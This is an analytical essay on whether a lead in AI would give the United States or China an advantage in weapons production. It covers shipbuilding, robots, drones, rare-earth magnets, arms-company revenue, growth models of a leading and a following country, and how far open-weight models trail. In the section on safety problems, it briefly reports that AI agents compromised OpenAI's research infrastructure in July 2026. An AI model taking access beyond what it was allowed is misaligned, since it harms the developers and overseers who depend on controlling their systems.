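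If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run seven times as many copies has an advantage in AI. That advantage would matter a great deal if AI agents were designing parts, running simulations and controlling robots at tens of thousands of suppliers. But arms production is a small part of any large economy in peacetime, and China's government could give it priority, so a tenth of the world's AI computing power might well be enough to support it.

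### Ships, robots, drones and magnets

China accounts for over half of the world's shipbuilding, according to *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The United States builds very few large merchant ships. Merchant orders keep Chinese welders and parts makers in work between naval orders, whereas American yards depend heavily on government orders. China's advantage is smaller for the vessels that are hardest to build, since a yard that makes bulk carriers would need new equipment and years of training to build a nuclear-powered submarine. It could switch to supply ships or repairs much sooner.

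Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as American factories and eleven times as many as German ones. These figures come from *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a 2026 commentary by Andreas Urbanski for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Chinese robot makers also supplied over 57 per cent of their home market that year, overtaking foreign makers for the first time, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

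Most of these robots are fixed machines that do one job, such as assembly or sorting, rather than the flexible robots that could transform a shipyard. China also made about 90 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, but that was only 12,800 machines, many of which went to laboratories and training centres. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Cheung (2025) lists weaknesses in the industry, including dependence on foreign AI processors and high-end actuators (the parts that move a robot's joints).

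Even very heavy automation has so far brought modest savings. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* describes a Chang'an car factory, opened in 2024, that needs so few people it could in theory run in the dark. It can make cars for 20 per cent less than factories using traditional methods. That is a big saving for a car maker, but far smaller than the 75 per cent cut in the example of countries A and B.

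China dominates commercial drone manufacturing, led by the company DJI (The Wire China, *Why Washington Needs a Robotics Strategy*, 2026). For military drones, the best production figures come from Ukraine, which built around four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025, according to Urbanski. The Pentagon's drone initiative had ordered 22,320 systems by the middle of 2026 and received fewer than 3,000. Even the full order would equal only about half of one per cent of Ukraine's yearly output, so the United States was ordering very few drones as well as receiving them slowly.

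Urbanski cites an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year if the government told them to. That would be about 250 times Ukraine's output and close to the number of smartphones the world buys in a year. The figure is best read as a guess at assembly capacity alone, because each drone would also need a battery, several motors and a warhead.

The motors also need rare-earth magnets. According to Urbanski's 2026 figures, China makes between 90 and 98 per cent of the magnets used in drone motors and robot actuators, and it has been tightening its export controls since 2025. Minerals under Chinese control go into more than 80,000 components across some 1,900 American weapons systems. This worries Western planners more than any of the other comparisons, and with reason, because a country with too few robots can still build drones slowly, but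 it can't build its ordinary motor designs without magnets.

### The largest arms companies

The United States is far ahead in a ranking by sales. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes a yearly list of the 100 largest arms companies. These companies earned a record $766 billion in arms revenue in 2025, up 7.7 per cent after inflation, according to the December 2026 edition by Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues. The state news outlet Sputnik relays SIPRI's figures for China in *中国八家公司进入2025年全球百强军工企业* (2026), and Xinhua, also a state outlet, relays those for Japan and South Korea in *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026).

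| Where the companies are based | Companies in the top 100 | Arms revenue in 2025 | Share of total | Real growth since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 | $352 billion | 46% | 3.6% |
| Europe, without Russia | 27 | $182 billion | 24% | 13% |
| China | 8 | $98 billion | 13% | 3.2% |
| Russia | 2 | $45.5 billion | 6% | 21% |
| Japan | 6 | $17.7 billion | 2% | 23% |
| South Korea | 4 | $16.3 billion | 2% | 18% |

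The American share is the lowest in the series, down from 51 per cent in 2020. American sales are still growing, but more slowly than Europe's, and the list has five fewer American companies than in 2020.

The two fastest-growing companies, Anduril and Palantir, both specialise in AI and entered the ranking for the first time. Anduril's arms revenue rose by 115 per cent to $2.0 billion and Palantir's by 67 per cent to $1.4 billion. Their combined $3.4 billion is less than half of one per cent of the total and about a twentieth of what Lockheed Martin earned. SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) treats their growth as a sign of the growing importance of military AI. Their growth is good evidence that armed forces want to buy AI, but little evidence of whether AI makes weapons cheaper to build, since much of what these companies sell is software or new kinds of drone.

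Revenue is a poor measure of how many weapons a country makes, because it also depends on arms prices, which are often arbitrary. In China, for example, the main arms companies could for years charge their costs plus 5 per cent, so they earned more when equipment cost more to make. In 2019 the government began to push prices down by holding more tenders and negotiating harder. Rzeczpospolita reports an analysis by Lucie Béraud-Sudreau and Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, another British think tank, which found that some suppliers now earn less for delivering the same number of systems. Between 2021 and 2025 revenue fell by 10 per cent at NORINCO, which makes land weapons, and by 14 per cent at CASC, which makes ballistic missiles, although China's defence spending rose.

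Some of the fall came from fewer orders rather than lower prices. China's arms revenues dropped by 10 per cent in 2024 after corruption allegations led officials to postpone or cancel major contracts, according to SIPRI. Analysts can't tell from revenue alone how much of a decline comes from lower missile prices and how much from fewer missiles.

Even the revenue figures are uncertain. SIPRI puts the Chinese aircraft maker AVIC's 2025 revenue at $21.2 billion, while the ranking by the trade publication Defense News puts it at $32.2 billion. Boeing's arms revenue rose partly because it delivered more aircraft, and partly because cost overruns and delays on two fixed-price contracts were much smaller than the year before. Converting yuan into dollars also distorts the comparison, because a dollar generally buys more labour in China than in America. The ranking also leaves out most of the civilian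 industry that could switch to making weapons in a war.

AI could make revenue even more misleading. If AI lets country A make four times as many missiles in the same working hours, and its government pays by the hour, the missile makers' revenue doesn't change, so an analyst who relied on SIPRI's ranking would miss the advantage that A's rivals fear.

### Urbanski's argument for China

Urbanski, who has worked on AI partnerships at Google and on military hardware at Airbus, thinks China is already in the stronger position. He argues that if unmanned systems do most of the fighting in the next conventional war, power will belong to whoever can combine AI with robotics and manufacture the most of these systems. Recent wars have used up drones and missiles very quickly. Russia fired more than 50,000 Shahed attack drones at Ukraine in 2025. In the war with Iran, the United States used about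 half its stock of Patriot interceptors, which will take four or five years to replace. Shrinking populations give China, Russia and Germany another reason to want machines that can fight.

A robot dog, a drone boat and a factory robot may all use the same kinds of actuator, battery and sensor, so a country that makes these parts cheaply for civilian customers can also make them cheaply for its army in the same factories. The parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much as those for a Chinese one. China built this advantage through early state support and competition among dozens of companies, as it did with electric cars. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* supports this account, concluding that China carried out much, though not all, of its Made in China 2025 strategy.

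America still leads China in AI, though a lead of four to eight months is short by the standards of weapons programmes. Urbanski believes that the lead has evaporated, partly because Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, but this is too strong. Urbanski's case for parity is mostly about models, and much less about how many chips are available to run them. Urbanski notes that China added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, against 51 in the United States. Electricity helps factories as well as data centres, but extra power won't let China run more AI if it is short of chips.

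The article also concedes that robots using AI still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks, by Stanford University's count, and that American companies such as Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving software. It acknowledges that China's armed forces have not fought a war since 1979, although Urbanski suspects that Russia will share its battlefield data in exchange for Chinese components.

The argument is strongest for small, cheap machines that armies lose by the thousand. For these, a few months' lead in software is unlikely to make up for having a small fraction of a rival's factories. The argument is weaker for submarines, advanced aircraft and large interceptors, which share fewer parts with consumer goods and need specialised suppliers that are scarce everywhere.

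### Could AI rebuild a weak industrial base?

The best answer to Urbanski is that today's factories might not matter for long. A country with a weak industrial base is short of skilled workers, experienced managers and people who know how to set up a production line. Sufficiently capable AI could supply much of that knowledge, and robots could do much of the work. Fedasiuk (2025), in *Beijing's "Robot Army" Isn't Science Fiction. It's Already Here*, writes that the United States is short of manual workers just as machine intelligence is becoming extremely cheap. If that intelligence could be turned into manual labour, the country with the best AI and the most chips would have the most to gain.

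Whether this would work depends on how fast the new capacity grows. Suppose China starts with nine times America's capacity, roughly the ratio in yearly robot installations, and grows by 10 per cent a year. If American capacity doubles every three years, America catches up in about 16 years. If it doubles every year, America catches up in less than four.

But China would also use AI in its factories. Suppose its capacity can grow as fast as America's, but starts growing eight months later. If capacity doubled every year, America's head start would cut China's advantage from nine to one to a little under six to one, where it would stay. To catch up in those eight months, America would have to double its capacity about every two and a half months. Factory capacity doesn't grow that fast today, and nobody knows whether it could if robots built robots.

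The reply is therefore much stronger if China can't do the same. Even with an equally good model, China might lack the chips to run it in most of its factories. American AI might also ease the worst shortages first, for example by finding a motor design that needs no rare earths. An overall ratio of nine to one would then matter less than it appears to.

### Allied factories

Using allies' factories would be quicker for the United States than building new ones. American, European, Japanese and South Korean companies earned $568 billion, or 74 per cent, of the arms revenue in SIPRI's list, while Chinese and Russian companies earned 19 per cent. South Korea and Japan are the largest shipbuilders after China. America's lead in AI already depends on a partner's factories, since Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design. This dependence exposes the United States to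 semiconductor supply shocks, although Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed.

Europe also has civilian plants that could make weapons. SIPRI reports that all of Rheinmetall's 2025 revenue came from arms, because the German company had sold its civilian businesses or converted them to military work. Urbanski would like car-making regions such as Detroit, Turin and the English Midlands to make military robots, since the skills and suppliers overlap. But car makers equip their plants for models they build for years, while Ukrainian drone makers change designs within weeks. Europe's phone makers failed to keep up with a similar pace, and all eventually left the business.

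Adding up allied revenue exaggerates what the United States could use. European companies are busy filling European orders. American law has long barred the Navy from buying ships built abroad unless the president makes an exception. Japanese and South Korean yards are within range of Chinese missiles, so they would be more useful for building up a fleet before a war than for replacing losses during one. Some companies may not want the work. Participants at a symposium held by NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, discussed separating defence divisions from their parent companies because of reputational risk.

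Allies would also want something in return. Urbanski fears that the Pentagon could cut off foreign access to the best American models, and wants Europe to have a robotics industry partly to give it something to bargain with. Allied plants also need Chinese magnets as much as American plants do. When magnet shipments stalled, some German car suppliers came close to stopping production.

### What would decide between them?

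A large American drone order would be a much better test of this question than total arms revenue or benchmark scores. If the Pentagon ordered a million drones with no Chinese parts, and new plants delivered most of them within a year at close to Chinese prices, it would be hard to argue that America's weak industrial base was a lasting handicap. If the plants had the orders and the money but still delivered only a small fraction of the drones, Urbanski's case would be much stronger.

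A plant could expand because it had the money to hire thousands of people rather than because of AI. If AI were the cause, output per worker would rise sharply, or robots would take on unfamiliar jobs without weeks of programming. The threefold difference in the cost of robot parts should also shrink. The most useful comparison would be between similar American and Chinese factories over the same months. If Chinese plants using slightly older models improved just as fast, the American lead in AI would not be making up for the lack of factories.

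Magnet production is a narrower test that is harder to manipulate. Building a supply outside China requires opening refineries and magnet plants and finding people who know how to run them. If AI can shorten that from many years to one or two, it can probably do the same for other industries where the United States is weak. The measure for allied capacity is the time between an American order and the delivery of a finished ship or missile from a foreign plant, including the time the two governments take to agree on who may build it.

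## Would an early lead grow or fade?

Factories and stocks of weapons take years to build, so a country that leads in AI gains little in defence production if its rival catches up within months. Technological leads usually fade, because copying is cheaper than inventing. But AI can help design better AI, and it could run robots that build more robots, so some analysts think a lead in AI would grow by itself.

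### Strategic and economic advantage

A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead, even a slight one, brings in the money, data and machines that widen it. This differs from a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough at a given moment to allow world domination. Sytsma, who introduced the term "decisive economic advantage", notes that a country could gain one gradually, without ever being able to dominate the world by force. Sytsma leaves open whether this economic advantage would then bring military power.

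People who expect a decisive strategic advantage usually expect it to come from AI that does AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* collects statements of this view. They argue that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, human researchers will no longer limit the pace of progress, so the first to reach that point will extend its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could plausibly be decisive. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. It is too early to judge that prediction, but in April 2026 a leading Chinese model was only about eight months behind.

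### A model of a leader and a follower

Sytsma's model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap, x, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, measures how much more of its economy's work the leader does with AI. The hardware gap, h, measures how much more the leader has of the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Zero means the two sides are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, and doubling the gap again makes it sixteenfold.

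Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

Change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)

Change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if that is above zero)

Change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The last equation includes y, the gap in income per person. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, y is x + z, or x + h when hardware is too scarce to run all the AI the leader wants to use. If it responds slowly, the leader needs years to build the machines and buildings that its better technology justifies, so the income gap opens more slowly.

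| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Technology self-feedback. Below zero, the follower catches up by copying; above zero, better AI helps the leader to build better AI still | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Deployment self-feedback: how fast the follower catches up in using AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
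| λh | Hardware self-feedback: how fast the follower catches up in chips and data centres | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's AI improves through wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much of its extra income the leader puts into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| η | How productive an AI agent is compared with a human worker, which affects the size of z | 1 to 16 |
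| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |
| δ | The share of capital that wears out each year, which sets the pace of slow investment | 0.07 to 0.12 |

A self-feedback of −0.14, for example, would halve a gap every five years if nothing else affected it. The upper limit for η assumes that an AI agent works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 and gets up to four times as much done per hour.

### When does the gap close?

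The simplest case is the one in which the head start has ended and hardware is plentiful. The three temporary terms and the hardware shortage drop out, leaving:

Change in x = λx·x + β·z

Change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

Suppose that both gaps grow or shrink at the same rate, r. The change in x is then r·x, and the change in z is r·z. Moving the self-feedback terms to the left gives (r − λx)·x = β·z and (r − λz)·z = ρ·x. Multiplying these two equations together and cancelling x and z leaves:

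(r − λx)(r − λz) = βρ

This quadratic equation has two solutions for r, whose sum is λx + λz and whose product is λxλz − βρ. Any path the gaps can take is a mixture of the two solutions, so the gaps close permanently only if both are negative. Both are negative exactly when their sum is negative and their product is positive, so the follower catches up if λx + λz is below zero and λxλz is larger than βρ.

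The sum of the two self-feedbacks must act to close gaps, and their product, λxλz, must exceed βρ, the strength of the loop in which better AI leads to wider use and wider use leads to better AI. If AI improves itself, so that λx is above zero, the follower can't meet the second condition, because deployment self-feedback, λz, is always negative in the model. That makes λxλz negative, while βρ is never below zero.

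In the "scaling wall", one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, AI progress stalls and advantages fade quickly. Both self-feedbacks are −0.25, while β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the self-feedbacks (0.0625) is larger than the product of β and ρ (0.005), so the gaps close. The slower of the two solutions for r is about −0.18, which means a gap halves roughly every four years.

In the "development flywheel", AI doesn't improve itself, and the follower copies almost as fast as before, so both self-feedbacks are −0.2. But β and ρ are both 0.9, because AI gets much better with use and people use it much more as it gets better. The gaps grow because the product of β and ρ, 0.81, is larger than the product of the self-feedbacks, 0.04. The larger solution for r is 0.7, so each gap doubles about once a year. Starting from a lead of 10 per cent, the leader would be a hundred times ahead in under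 six years.

In practice the leader would run short of chips long before that. With hardware scarce and investment fast, the same case gives an r of about 0.15, and the gaps double every four and a half years. The gaps still grow because the leader spends some of its extra income on more hardware, so it uses more AI and learns from using it.

### What 4,000 simulations show

Nobody knows the real values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain value at random from its range. The runs covered head starts of three months to two years, with fast and slow investment. After 20 simulated years, the follower was on course to catch up in about a fifth of the runs, and the income gap had reached a hundredfold in about half.

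The model doesn't include weapons, but a gap that large would matter for them because the leader could match the follower's entire income with 1 per cent of its own. To open that gap from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. The remaining runs, a little over a quarter, were diverging much more slowly. Their leaders were on average only 30 per cent richer than the followers after 20 years, which is a decisive economic advantage by Sytsma's definition but far short of dominance.

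Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had self-improving AI, partly because most of the 4,000 runs had it. Every value of λx between −0.3 and 0.5 is equally likely, and AI is self-improving when λx is above zero. Five-eighths of the range is above zero, so about 2,500 runs should have had self-improving AI.

| Outcome after 20 years | With self-improving AI (about 2,500 runs) | Without it (about 1,500 runs) |
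|---|---|---|
| Follower catching up | None | 56% |
| Gap growing, but below a hundredfold | 22% | 38% |
| Hundredfold gap | 78% | 5% |

Without self-improvement, only about one run in twenty reaches the hundredfold gap, and the follower is catching up in more than half of the runs. Someone who gives self-improving AI a one-in-ten chance of arriving should expect a hundredfold gap in about 13 per cent of cases, rather than half.

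The upper limit of 0.5 rests on a chain of guesses. Sytsma starts from research suggesting that AI software now doubles in efficiency every six months, and that automating AI research would speed this up three to six times. Sytsma assumes that the speed-up is fourfold, that half of the gain improves technology across the economy, and that a quarter of that improvement stays out of the follower's reach. If only a tenth stayed out of reach, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and the share of runs with self-improving AI would fall from five-eighths to two-fifths.

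Sytsma also uses the result in a way that doesn't match how it was calculated. The calculation estimates how fast the leader would pull away each year, but in the model λx multiplies the existing lead. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For larger leads, the model makes the gap grow faster than the original estimate supports.

A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common, but it hardly changes how often the follower catches up. With fast investment, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46 per cent of runs, and a two-year head start did so in 62 per cent. The follower was catching up in about a fifth of runs in both cases. If the model is right, it is a mistake to judge a lead only by its length.

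### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a simple test of whether AI could keep improving itself. Suppose researchers double their effort on AI algorithms but have no more chips. If the algorithms become at least twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, which makes the algorithms twice as good again. If each doubling of effort brings only 0.7 of a doubling in quality, progress levels off after a roughly tenfold gain. Estimates from past research leave both outcomes possible, with a good chance that each doubling of effort brings more than one doubling in quality. Even then, the process would eventually reach some other limit.

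The most detailed evidence on how much AI now contributes to AI research comes from OpenAI, one of the leading developers. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its research staff were running 3.1 working days of AI agents for each day they worked themselves. The company also says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

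The coding agents improved quickly during the year. Between March and October, the share of tasks they completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

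These figures don't show that research as a whole is twice as fast. The formula for the share of a weapon's cost that AI reaches applies to research too. If agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly, progress would be at most 1.85 times as fast. Even that is generous, because 46 per cent is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over. For the fourfold speed-up that Sytsma assumes, agents would have to do three-quarters of the work instantly. OpenAI expects progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power will remain limited. But an agent that went from 13 to 35 per cent in seven months could get much closer to three-quarters within a year or two.

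Safety problems can also slow the leader down. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the newest models it intended to release. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist later called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Sytsma's model leaves out such delays because it assumes that the leader's AI is reliable and controllable.

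For a lead to grow, self-improvement also has to help the leader more than copying helps the follower. The best evidence for this would be a widening gap between American and Chinese models. If Chinese developers stay about eight months behind while American ones automate most of their research, copying is probably offsetting the leader's gains from self-improvement.

### Could the follower still stop it?

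Sytsma also tested two sets of policies that the follower adopts only once the leader's income is five times its own, using the runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap. "Full-stack denial" would restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and make it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" would use technical standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other countries.

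| Policy | Hundredfold gaps prevented, with self-improving AI | Hundredfold gaps prevented, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only about 1.3 years on average when AI improved itself and the gap still occurred. The average delay was almost seven years when AI didn't improve itself.

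Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower started early. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial was three times as effective as weak denial even when both started late, and starting strong denial somewhat earlier made little difference.

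Sytsma's policies also do poorly against self-improving AI largely because they have so little effect on it. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the simulations allow values up to 0.5. A value of 0.25, for example, would fall to 0.19, so the lead would keep growing. Halting the leader's training altogether might work much better, but the follower would need a way to impose this. A country with a fifth of the leader's income may have little left to withhold, unless it controls something like the supply of rare-earth magnets.

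### What the model leaves out

The model has only one good, so it has no arms sector, and a lead in software counts the same as a lead in missile production. It also doesn't explicitly include trade between the two sides. Trade could spread the leader's technology, or lead the follower to buy AI products instead of learning to make them.

The leader also never starts behind in technology, deployment or hardware. That excludes a situation much like today's, in which the United States has better AI and more chips but China has far more robots and factories. If China used AI in its factories sooner, it could learn from doing so and narrow the technology gap. A negative ξ would represent this in the equations, but none of the 4,000 runs uses one.

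Finally, the model holds the feedbacks at the same strength for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a gap that grows without limit in the model would instead level off at a very large but finite size. The hundredfold figure is best read as a sign that the gap is growing fast, not as a forecast of how rich the leader would be.

### Davidson's argument from faster growth

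In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, makes what he calls a speculative argument based on the size of economies. Today's economies grow roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays larger by the same ratio. But if AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn output into more workers, which would produce more output. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains why growth might then speed up. A larger economy also makes more discoveries, so doubling every input, including workers, more than doubles output.

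Davidson uses a formula in which the growth rate rises in proportion to output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k sets the pace of growth. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger grows by 2 per cent a year at first and the smaller by 1 per cent.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio |
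|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

For the first 20 years, the lead grows so slowly that the smaller country might not notice anything unusual. Most of the divergence comes in the last decade. In year 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth before physical limits set in. Davidson thinks those limits are far away, and that output could eventually double in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

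In the formula, the advantage also comes from size rather than better technology, so the smaller country falls behind even if its AI is just as good. Leading in AI helps only if it makes a country larger or lets its growth speed up earlier.

The first problem is trade. Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so what matters is the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded freely with each other and had the same AI, their combined economy would outgrow America's. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of the world's output for its lead to grow. Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70 per cent if AI raised its share as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's. Together with its allies, it already has more than half.

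Even a country that large couldn't make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and if the United States cut off trade, it would have to recreate decades of ASML's work. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output by two-thirds. If output then doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months. A country could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to separate to get better terms. So a lack of self-sufficiency would make outgrowing the world harder, but not impossible. The calculation leaves out what a rival might do during those 19 months, since Davidson deliberately sets military responses aside.

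Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Rivals can study the leader's products instead of making the same discoveries themselves. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, helped others build similar models even though it revealed few details. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of the leader's AI, or buy the leader's robots and take them apart.

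American companies would have strong reasons to help other countries expand their production. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American company could earn a great deal by having its AI run a German factory. The robots made there would already be in Germany and could build the next generation. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that make the United States richer.

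Copying might still be too slow. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster while its rival's engineers worked at today's pace, a product that took them a year to copy would end up a century out of date at today's rate of progress. But the rival would have AI too, though perhaps several months older, and copying with clues should be easier than inventing from scratch. The outcome depends on how much worse the older AI is and whether companies in the leading country sell their best models abroad.

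Davidson also considers whether a bloc would fear setting a precedent. If 51 per cent of the world economy can abandon the other 49 per cent, part of the winning bloc could later abandon the rest. Shared political beliefs or binding agreements might reassure its members. A single country would have less to worry about, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. An American-led bloc would be the most likely to do this, by extending its export controls on AI chips. A small group that seized power in the United States might also try. Even then the lead might not last, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. But if the leader had claimed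 most of the energy and materials in space before they caught up, it could make its advantage permanent.

### Robots that build robots

The growth rates in Davidson's argument require both research and physical production to speed up. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast production could speed up if AI could do all the work that people do. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, doing work that people are paid $30 an hour to do, would pay for itself in about six weeks. Companies would build as many robots as they could, and the robots would build more robots, factories and power stations.

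Binder calculates that an economy without human workers would take roughly a year to make a complete copy of itself, or somewhat under two years with construction delays. The calculation uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A car factory needs steel, for example, and a steel mill needs electricity and machinery. It assumes the production methods of 2017 and no new inventions. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it lacks the workers to staff new factories.

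Today's industry couldn't switch to this pace at once. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind Binder's article, notes that the American economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to grow rapidly. Binder expects the economy's overall output to take several years to double after human-level AI arrives. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and then two more to double again.

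Binder answers some common objections well. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. Mining is about 1 per cent of output, so even much more expensive minerals would slow growth only a little. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would still double about every two years, instead of every year.

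The weakest part of the case is its starting assumption that robots will be able to replace human workers. Binder argues that any AI able to do every job on a computer could also control a robot, but robots using AI still fail most everyday tasks. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show how quickly factories could multiply without human workers but contain no evidence about when, or whether, robots will be able to replace them.

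An economy growing at full speed would also make very few weapons, because weapons don't add to productive capacity. By Binder's figures, an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. After four years it would be about five times its original size, compared with sixteen times for one that reinvested everything. Arming heavily from the start would therefore leave a country with about a third of the capacity it could have had, but waiting would leave it vulnerable in the meantime, even if it led in industrial capacity.

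Faster growth also increases the advantage from a short lead. The table shows how much more a leader could produce than a rival that began with equal factories and followed the same growth path later.

| Output doubles every | Leader's output after an 8-month head start | Leader's output after a 2-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.02 times the rival's | 1.05 times |
| Year | 1.6 times | 4 times |
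| 3 months | 6.3 times | 256 times |

An eight-month lead hardly matters at today's growth rates. If output doubled every year, the leader would produce about 60 per cent more of everything, including weapons. A rival could offset even that large advantage by spending a greater share of its output on arms. The lead would become overwhelming only if growth were much faster. So if growth keeps speeding up, the gap in weapons production can widen even while the rival stays exactly eight months behind.

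The two countries wouldn't start with equal industrial capacity, however. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI but still achieve industrial dominance. They expect an early phase in which AI directs human workers, before robots can reproduce themselves. China could do well in that phase with slightly older AI, because it already has the factories and the workers. If industrial capacity doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of more than three years to overcome a ninefold Chinese advantage.

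## How quickly could rivals catch up?

AI can give a country an advantage in making weapons only once its factories use it, and only until its rival's factories do too. "Diffusion" can mean a technology's spread to other countries or through one country's industry and armed forces, and the two can happen at very different speeds. A rival's developers might match a new AI model within months, while its missile plants might take years to change how they work. Sytsma's model also separates the two, as a technology gap and a deployment gap.

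Suppose that country A gets a new AI model and country B gets an equally good one four months later. If both then take three years to reorganise their missile factories around it, A finishes four months before B. But if B takes only two years, it finishes 28 months after A got its model, which is eight months before A finishes.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far a model trails by finding the first date on which a leading model scored as well. Raschka (2026) did this for open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The lag drops with each release and grows until the next one,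 so averages are more reliable than any single figure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in hacking skills. Other estimates come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post that draws on 17 benchmarks.

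| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public models, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models on long tasks | 4.4 |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
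| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, April 2026 | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models on public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models on private tests | 8 to 10 |

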